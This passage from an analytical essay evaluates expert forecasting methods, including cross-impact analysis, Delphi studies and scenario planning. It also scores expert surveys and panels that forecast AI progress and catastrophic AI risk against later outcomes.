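The ratings of the starting conditions may also have benefited from hindsight. The paper does not say when the company judged whether a project's approach had been appropriate. If it did so after a project had failed, it probably rated the approach as inappropriate, and the model's prediction of failure would then have relied on knowledge of the outcome. The 189 predictions also come from only 21 projects, and they are not independent of one another, because late delivery, an annoyed client and poor profit often occur together. *Predicting the Impact of Multiple Risks on Project Performance*, by Bañuls, López and colleagues, later reported similar success, but it again used projects from one engineering company, so it adds little independent evidence.

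### Can experts judge pairs of events?

Gordon conceded that nobody had shown experts to be better at judging links between events than at judging single events. A small pilot at Aalto University in Finland suggests they may be worse at judging links.

In *Eliciting Expert Judgements for Probabilistic Cross-Impact Assessment*, Lyly (2020) asked five students whether the pandemic would delay bachelor's degrees in the coming academic year. The students gave probabilities for four factors, including the state of the pandemic and the share of teaching that would be online, and rated the links between them from −3 to 3. They also answered eight test questions with known answers for each kind of judgement.

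The students were better calibrated on the plain probabilities than on the links, even though Lyly used a more lenient standard for the links, where their ranges needed to contain the truth only 60% of the time. By a 90% standard, only two of the five would have passed. Their first ratings also contradicted each other, so no set of probabilities could fit them, and Lyly had to widen some of the ranges. One resulting range implied that a critical pandemic could make a mix of online and classroom teaching anything from 70% less likely to 40% more likely.

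The students found the ratings quick and easy to give and were satisfied with them. A survey showing that participants liked a cross-impact exercise is therefore poor evidence that it produced good judgments.

Five students and eight questions are far too few for a firm conclusion, and specialists may understand links in their own field better. Lyly did not score the forecasts, but one can now be checked. The students thought the most likely course of the pandemic was that infections in Finland would stay at or below their July 2020 level, with a probability between 37% and 55%. Infections rose far above that level in the autumn.

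### The same inputs, different answers

Several studies test how much the results depend on the calculation. They don't compare the results with actual events, so they can't show that a result is right, but they can show that some must be wrong. Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues (2011) were helping South Africa's government plan for computer skills and wanted to know whether cross-impact analysis was robust. In *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities*, they adjusted the probabilities in two previously published matrices, both with a simulation like Gordon's and with equations devised by Murray Turoff. Turoff's technique treats the most or least likely event as settled, recalculates the rest, and repeats.

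The table shows four of the ten events in the larger matrix.

| Event | Original probability | After the simulation | After Turoff's equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% | 6% |
| 5 | 60% | 76% | 6% |
| 8 | 50% | 52% | 70% |

Whatever the true chance of event 5 is, at least one of the two adjusted figures is wrong by 35 percentage points or more. The two methods also ranked the events differently by expected impact. The simulation's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the original ranking, while the ranking from Turoff's equations had a correlation of −0.19, or practically no relationship. A ministry that used such a ranking to decide where to spend money could therefore get a different answer by changing software.

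Mphahlele and colleagues were right not to call either technique better. The simulation stayed closer to the experts' original numbers, but that is an advantage only if those numbers were accurate. The project model that made so few errors used an equation from Turoff's method.

Many analysts skip the probabilities and rank events by adding up their direct effects on the others. *Stability of cross impact matrices* (2022) shows that the ranking can change significantly when indirect effects are included. Suppose event A directly affects only B, with a strength of 3. B has an effect of 2 on each of C, D and E, and C has an effect of 2 on each of D and E. By direct effects, B ranks first with 6, C second with 4, and A third with 3. A chain of two effects counts as their product, so A's influence through B adds 3 × 2 for each of three events, or 18. A's total is then 21, B's is 14, and C's is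 still 4.

In some matrices, the ranking never settles as longer chains are included. *Stability of cross impact matrices* advises managers to look for missing links in such cases, because matrices with more direct links are less likely to be unstable. This is reasonable if the links exist, but a group that adds links until the ranking settles may make its matrix more stable without making it more accurate.

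### Matrices filled in by language models

Filling in a large matrix takes a panel days of tedious work. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross gave the job to a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts argued about 15 factors, gave each three possible states, and agreed on 1,890 scores, one for every link, each with a confidence rating. A program then generated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050. A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, including a trade unionist and an environmentalist, was told to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions and chose one of the 10,000.

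Ross and Ross tested whether scenarios survive random changes to the scores. But the model supplied both the confidence rating for each score and the size of the random changes. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong score for a link, the scenarios that depend on that link may look robust. The confidence intervals around the results are also easy to misread. With 10,000 runs, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about one percentage point, but this measures only the randomness of the simulation, not how likely Germany is to reach net zero. The full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, let a reader trace the reasons for any score, which few human workshops allow.

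Testing such a matrix on past events would have the same problem as the Minuteman trial, because the model's training data includes accounts of what happened. The test would have to use events that occur after the model's training ended. Since a new set of scenarios takes days rather than months to produce, researchers could build matrices for many groups of questions that resolve within a few months. They could then compare the resulting probabilities with those the same model gives when asked about each event directly. That comparison would show how much the matrix contributes, and would be a much larger test of cross-impact analysis than any so far.

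### Does coherence improve accuracy?

One theoretical argument for cross-impact analysis is that it makes a set of probabilities coherent. This should help for a mathematical reason that goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. If a set of probabilities is incoherent, the closest coherent set, measured by the sum of the squared changes, has a lower total squared error whatever happens.

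Suppose a panel gives three scenarios probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, although exactly one of them must happen. The total is 120%. Subtracting the same amount from each gives the closest coherent set, about 43%, 33% and 23%. Dividing each figure by 1.2 is more common and gives about 42%, 33% and 25%. The table shows the total squared error in each case.

| What happens | Original | Closest coherent set | Divided by 1.2 |
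|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.514 |
| Second scenario | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.681 |
| Third scenario | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.847 |

Using the closest coherent set improves the score by 0.013 whichever scenario happens, but this gain is tiny compared with the difference between expecting the right scenario and expecting the wrong one. Dividing by 1.2 gives an equally coherent result but makes the score worse if the first scenario happens. Cross-impact programs don't usually look for the closest coherent set, so their adjustments aren't guaranteed to improve the score. In the South African experiment, a probability moved from 60% to 6%.

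Coherence can also help identify careful forecasters. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening has probably not thought hard about it. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues asked forecasters extra related questions, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. The result is encouraging for anyone who collects cross-impact judgments, which can be checked for coherence in many places. However, the gain came partly from identifying better forecasters, so it isn't evidence that correcting a panel's combined matrix would help as much.

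### Markets that link events

Traders can also supply the links between events. DAGGRE, a project at George Mason University, took part in the same IARPA tournament as the Good Judgment Project, and its successor SciCast covered science and technology. Both let people bet on one event on the condition that another happened. Suppose traders give the railway station the same probabilities as the expert in the previous section, 40% overall and 70% with the housing estate. When the council approves the estate, the station's price moves to 70% at once. If the two events were traded in separate, unlinked markets, the station's price would stay at 40% until someone noticed the news and traded.

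If the traders were right about the link, the expected Brier score for the station after the news is 0.21 in the linked market and 0.30 in the slow one. If the estate makes no difference, the scores are 0.33 and 0.24. A false link worsens the expected score by 0.09, the same amount by which a true link improves it, at least until someone corrects the price. Links should help most with questions that few people watch, because traders on popular questions will react to the news within minutes without them.

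The overall accuracy of DAGGRE or SciCast can't show whether the links helped, because each project also had its own volunteers, questions and rules. A fair test would randomly assign traders to linked and separate markets on the same questions. Even if the linked market were clearly more accurate, that would support cross-impact analysis only indirectly, because traders lose points for betting on a false link and others can correct it the next day, while a panel fills in its matrix once and rarely learns which entries were wrong.

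### Zwicky's engines

The best-known success story for morphological analysis is about jet engines. Fritz Zwicky listed their basic features, such as whether an engine carries its own oxygen and whether it burns fuel continuously or in pulses, and combined them in every possible way. By the usual account, his 1943 list had 576 combinations and included the engines of Germany's V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket, which were both still secret.

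Including them took no foresight, because Robert Goddard had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 and inventors had patented pulsed jet engines decades before the war. Any list that combined the known features would have contained both types. A forecast would have required judging that Germany was more likely to build these two than the other 574.

Zwicky also credited the method with his own inventions in jet propulsion. It may well have helped him, since a systematic list draws attention to combinations that nobody has tried. But he was an exceptionally original scientist who had inferred dark matter in 1933, and his career doesn't show what an ordinary engineer would gain from the method. Finding out would take an experiment in which some engineers use a morphological box, others spend the same time on the problem in their own way, and judges rate the designs without knowing who produced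 them.

#### A fair test of the lists

The method's usefulness for forecasting is easier to test. A reviewer could take old studies whose forecast period has ended, work out which combination describes what happened, and check whether the analysts kept it. The reviewer would also need to know what share of the possible combinations each study kept, to compare the result with chance. If ten studies each kept 3% of the combinations at random, the chance that at least four of them kept the correct one would be about 1 in 7,000.

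But random choice is too weak a baseline, because some futures are more likely than others. In most plans, many things stay as they are. The invented transport plan in the previous section has six dimensions with four values each, which gives 4,096 combinations. A forecaster could, with little effort, keep only those that differ from the present in at most two dimensions. One combination has no changes, 18 have one and 135 have two, for a total of 154, or just under 4%. A group that spent several days reducing the list to about 130 should do better than this rule.

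The reviewer should not credit the analysts for excluding logical contradictions, such as free parking that earns parking fees, because that takes no knowledge of the future. The reviewer would also have to leave out anything the client controls. If a government commissions a study of bomb shelters and then adopts one of the policies the study did not rule out, the match shows only that the government followed the advice. Near misses should be recorded too, since a list that gets five of six dimensions right may still have been useful.

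The same test would work for cross-impact balance, which also produces a short list. Roponen and Salo's probabilistic method gives every combination a probability, so a reviewer could instead apply ordinary scoring rules and compare its score with that of a forecast that treats the factors as independent.

### Do scenarios widen people's thinking?

Many scenario planners would object that accuracy is the wrong test. Herman Kahn's scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s and Pierre Wack's oil scenarios for Shell in the 1970s were meant to make generals and executives think more flexibly. A colleague recalled that Wack considered probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". According to Millett, planners in this tradition want clients to treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each.

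The objection is fair to raise against anyone who marks a scenario wrong because it didn't happen. But treating four scenarios as equally likely is itself a judgment about probability, and a poor one if one of them is far-fetched. Millett adds that, in his experience, clients don't treat them equally anyway. They prefer the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect wishful thinking and the company's culture. He favours assigning probabilities because it forces people to look at likely futures they dislike.

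The claim that scenarios broaden thinking can also be tested. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes a report that found little evidence that foresight methods work, and attributes this to the field's lack of interest in evaluating them. It calls this "a yellow light, not a red one", since missing evidence is not evidence of failure. In the scenario planners' favour, it adds that better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better policy, because policymakers often ignore them. Policymakers could ignore scenarios too.

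In experiments for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As the specialists imagined more ways for each outcome to come about, they raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that the total for mutually exclusive ones exceeded 100%. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers, who had been the better forecasters, and it made their forecasts less accurate.

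Considering more possible futures therefore helps people who are too sure of one, but hurts those who already take several seriously. An organiser who wants both scenarios and forecasts should collect the probabilities before the group starts developing scenarios. Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% afterwards is not enough, because the organiser still can't tell which ones the scenarios inflated.

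## How well have expert panels forecast AI progress?

Panels in the early 1970s greatly overestimated how fast AI would advance, while most panels since 2022 have underestimated it. Forecasts made in 2016 erred in both directions. Correcting a current forecast for experts' past errors therefore requires choosing which period's errors to use.

### The Delphi study of 1973

*Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) describes a Delphi study of products that AI might make possible. Their IEEE Spectrum article, *Intelligent machines are on the way* (1974), gives a fuller account. The study started with a list of 21 products, and 41 AI experts took part in three rounds of questionnaires. The table compares five of the expected dates with what happened.

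| Product | Prototype expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of people by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Police matched fingerprints by computer by the early 1980s, but reliable face recognition took until the 2010s |
| Factory robot that coordinates a camera and a hand | About 1980 | Car makers had such robots by the early 1980s |
| Machine that can learn any new game, up to master level | 1980 | DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi from their rules in 2017 |
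| Tutor nearly as good as a human teacher | Early 1980s | Nothing close until the language models of the 2020s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Software matched professional transcribers on some recordings in about 2016 |

The forecasts for narrow devices were about right, but they took little foresight. Hitachi, for example, already had a robot that used a television camera to pick objects off a conveyor belt. The products that needed a broad grasp of language or the ability to learn new tasks arrived 30 to 40 years late, as did the machines for translating languages and taking IQ tests that RAND's panel forecast in 1964.

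Firschein and his colleagues warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate what is possible later. They also contacted critics of the field, one of whom compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and thinks he has solved part of the problem of reaching the Moon. Their article lists obstacles, such as the amount of background knowledge needed to work out what "it" refers to in a sentence. The list has proved much more accurate than the dates. A panel that had estimated how long each obstacle would take to overcome might have given later dates.

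The study also had practical problems. The three rounds took each participant about five hours, and some who disagreed with the approach answered half-heartedly. The organisers asked participants to rate their own expertise, but most of the ratings were near "moderately expert" because true experts were modest and novices were not.

Other computer scientists of the time were more cautious about human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American researchers. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first group was clearly wrong. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, so the percentages measure only how much they disagreed.

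Armstrong and Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Most often, they predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later, much like the Japanese panels' recurring forecast for cancer metastasis.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

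AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of AI forecasting surveys. In 2016 it contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, or 21%, responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 738 respondents to the 2022 survey, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

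Respondents answer once and don't see each other's answers, so each survey is like the first round of a Delphi study. Leaving out the later rounds probably matters less than it would for a panel of twelve, since averaging hundreds of answers removes most individual errors. Averaging can't remove errors that most respondents share, or the effects of how questions are worded.

#### Tasks and occupations

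The surveys included two questions about when powerful AI would arrive. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table shows when each reached a 50% probability in the combined forecasts. The figures come from the 2016 paper, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

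| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but their forecast for when all occupations will be automatable doesn't reach 50% until 2116. These forecasts are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. If the first forecast is right, the chance that all occupations are automatable by 2047 must be at least 50%.

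The survey of 2,778 AI researchers can support a forecast of full automation in about twenty years or in about ninety, depending on whether the question asks about "tasks" or "occupations". Perhaps "tasks" makes people think of calculation and text, while "occupations" makes them think of nurses and judges. The large sample doesn't resolve this difference, whatever its cause.

#### Milestones

More specific questions are easier to check. The 2016 respondents estimated dates for 32 milestones and expected 20 of them to be reached within ten years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared such estimates with what happened, and the table shows some of its results.

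| Milestone | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players of the game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by then |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | Not by then |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |

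The researchers were too optimistic about a robot and a video game, and too pessimistic about writing code and giving open-ended answers. This is almost the reverse of 1973, when the forecasts for robots were roughly accurate and the dates predicted for language were far too early.

The forecasts changed quickly once language models became widely known. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, although the year for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The 2023 respondents also thought AI would probably be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028, and coding agents can now do both.

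The largest error was in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent to the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

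Some surveys of researchers contain no forecasts to score. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, so later events can't show whether it was accurate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

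The closest thing to a modern Delphi study of AI took place from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people selected for their accurate past forecasts) and 89 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts along the way. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. As in a Delphi study, participants gave private estimates, read each other's reasons and didn't have to agree. Unlike most Delphi panellists, they could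 talk to each other directly and had an incentive to be accurate, and about half had a record of accurate forecasts.

The discussion changed few minds about the risk of human extinction from AI, although the experts and superforecasters had read each other's arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The exchange didn't produce the artificial agreement that Dalkey saw among his students. But forecasts that differ by a factor of about eight cannot both be well calibrated, and the discussion didn't show which was closer to the truth.

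#### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. For four questions about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that occurred. Three concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

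| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event that happened, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, while always saying 50% would score 0.25. These are very poor scores, particularly for the superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy. However, they cover only four questions, which the institute singled out because the results were surprising.

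The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both climate technology and AI, but only on AI did this make them more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about new technology as much as knowledge of AI.

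Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. However, individuals failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The median forecast was slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

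### The panel that began in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy staff at think tanks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's new answers to a question from its first wave. Asking the same panel a question again can show how its opinion changes, while the AI Impacts surveys mostly compare one group of respondents with another.

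Some of the panel's short-range forecasts can already be checked. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared his own and other forecasts with events in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
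| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at an annual rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
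| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

This comparison is weakened by the fact that Todd scored his own forecasts and chose which questions to discuss. Most of the deadlines were also still two months away, which favours forecasters who expected rapid progress. These problems don't explain the results for programming, where AI reached more than twice Todd's forecast a year before the deadline.

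*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is a far better forecast than 2054, although it covers an easier achievement. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about 6% in the first year or so, which is when OpenAI's solution appeared. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

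Murphy and colleagues also noted that the panel's forecasts fell far short of those of the heads of AI companies. The company heads have so far been closer on tests, mathematics and revenue, but it is too early to judge their predictions of superintelligence.

Summaries of a panel's results can be contentious. In February 2026, the institute published superforecasters' answers about when AI would beat them on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for those answers and that the full report was more nuanced.

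### Trends and markets

Simple extrapolation seemed to rival expert panels in the tournament. According to the institute, simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores don't change slowly, and extrapolated forecasts of them depend on how one extends the trend.

Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 5% to 10% in a year. A straight-line forecast adds five points every year. Another method is to multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each year, here about 2.1. This often fits test scores better, since they tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%.

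| Years later | Straight line | Constant growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 30% | 69% |

Both columns extrapolate the same two results. Todd says he made roughly this mistake in his early forecasts because he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also had to choose which trend to extend, because AI had improved faster since 2024 and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster rate continued.

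*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, was one of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's review, though it came from neither a panel nor a simple trend. It describes AI very rapidly taking over AI research. Events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but revenue has grown faster. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. This overall accuracy is impressive, but with so many forecasts in circulation, one was likely to come close, and readers in 2025 could not have known which.

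Prediction markets and Metaculus are harder to compare with the panels, because a fair comparison needs identically worded questions answered on the same date. As the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations shows, a small difference in wording can matter more than any difference in method. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, whether from markets, Metaculus or surveys, can't be scored until it arrives or the deadlines pass. The contests on geopolitical questions suggest that a good market would have done about as well as a good poll, but they don't show that either would have foreseen the last four years of AI progress.

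### How many mistakes were there?

In the tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of these figures, about 1 in 32,000, and their happening would be overwhelming evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

But the results weren't independent. The same advances in language models raised scores on mathematics, exam questions and reading, so a forecaster who underestimated them would be wrong about all three. In the extreme case where the least likely result never happened without the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a 2.3% chance is still bad, but people who make many forecasts will occasionally be that unlucky.

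A standard formula shows how little related questions add. If the errors on *n* questions all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the average error is as informative as that from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.8, four questions are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Twenty are also worth only about 1.2, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.25. LEAP's questions on mathematics, programming and task length are probably related in the same way, and so is revenue, because people pay more for better models.

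The dozens of benchmark forecasts therefore represent perhaps two failures, an underestimate in 2022 and another in 2025, so counting each forecast as a separate failure is misleading. The 2025 underestimate is harder to excuse because forecasters had already seen the first, and it suggests they adjusted too little.

Forecasts of general abilities made in the 1960s and 1970s gave dates that were far too early, those made in 2016 were mixed, and those made in the 2020s have been too late. These are only three or four separate episodes, and the errors differ in direction. Muehlhauser mentions the view that AI's history of hype is a reason to expect current forecasts to be too optimistic. Applying that correction in 2022 or 2025 would have made the forecasts worse. Moving every date earlier because of the recent errors could also make forecasts worse if progress slows.

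### From benchmarks to timelines

So far, a good record of forecasting test scores hasn't shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

Forecasts of milestones and of human-level AI can move in opposite directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that included people who had taken part in 2016. Those repeat participants' combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. These shifts can be consistent, because someone can decide that games and translation are easier than they thought and that the remaining problems are harder. An organiser therefore can't simply convert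 an error in milestone dates into a correction to the forecast for human-level AI.

Economic effects are another reason for caution. According to Todd, most forecasters badly underestimated test scores but correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The error for the share of work done with AI was also much smaller than for mathematics and programming. A forecaster who had shifted every prediction earlier to match the test results would have been wrong about the economy.

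The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, however, shows that in mathematics at least, success on benchmarks did carry over to something more important. The problem had no known answer, and many people had thought that original work would lag far behind performance on tests with known answers.

Some intermediate questions will help show whose forecasts are more accurate. In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters a 1% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Organisers can also include questions that resolve sooner. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 2018 survey that asked what share of human tasks AI could perform and whether cars that can drive themselves anywhere would be available by the end of 2021. They weren't, so the organisers could learn within about three years which respondents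 had been too optimistic about self-driving cars.

### The revisions of November 2026

Two well-known groups of forecasters brought their timelines sharply forward in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even the member who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

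The AI Futures Project's main reason was an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. The estimate came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which guessed that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If that share is applied as an exponent, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up research that much until five months later.

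METR would not be surprised if the true overall factor were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. By the same calculation, AI's contribution would then be between about 1.2 and 2.4. AI is a useful research tool at the low end of that range, and at the high end it already speeds up progress more than everything else combined. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on one uncertain number from one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say their modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

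These revisions are new forecasts and don't show that the old ones were wrong. Sentinel and the AI Futures Project were reacting to much the same news about AI speeding up research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so a large revision isn't a fault in itself. Repeated revisions in one direction would be more worrying, because a forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year already has a reason to give it now.

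The forecast for 2027 may be hard to score even after the year is over. Whether a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI depends on internal results it may not publish, and no company has to make that choice. A panel of outsiders might have to judge whether the event has happened, as assessors in Japan had to do for the topics in the old surveys.

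## Can these methods estimate the risk from AI?

Researchers can check a forecast of AI progress against test scores or company revenue, often within a year or two. Estimates of catastrophic risk are much harder to check, because most of the events have never happened. Experts have still produced such estimates, mainly with Delphi panels. Some are precise enough to help with decisions, but the best-known ones cover so many different outcomes that it's hard to tell what they are probabilities of.

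### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI, from toxic content to systems that pursue their own goals. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the estimates cover the five years to September 2030.

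The organisers emailed people from a database of researchers and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let people nominate themselves on a public form. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people whom the organisers emailed or colleagues nominated, 163 took part, so about 40% of the panel must have come through professional networks or the public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than their peers. Participants assessed the severity only of risks in their own area, where they may be especially concerned, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency.

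Dropout was low for a Delphi study, with 214 people (79%) completing all three rounds. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the panel's answers, anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. The later questionnaires included each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged. The paper's main text doesn't report how the probabilities changed between rounds, so it gives no evidence that repeating the questions improved or even changed them. The researchers have published their data, so others could check how the probabilities changed.

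For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These answers show each expert's uncertainty, which single best guesses would not. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

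| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
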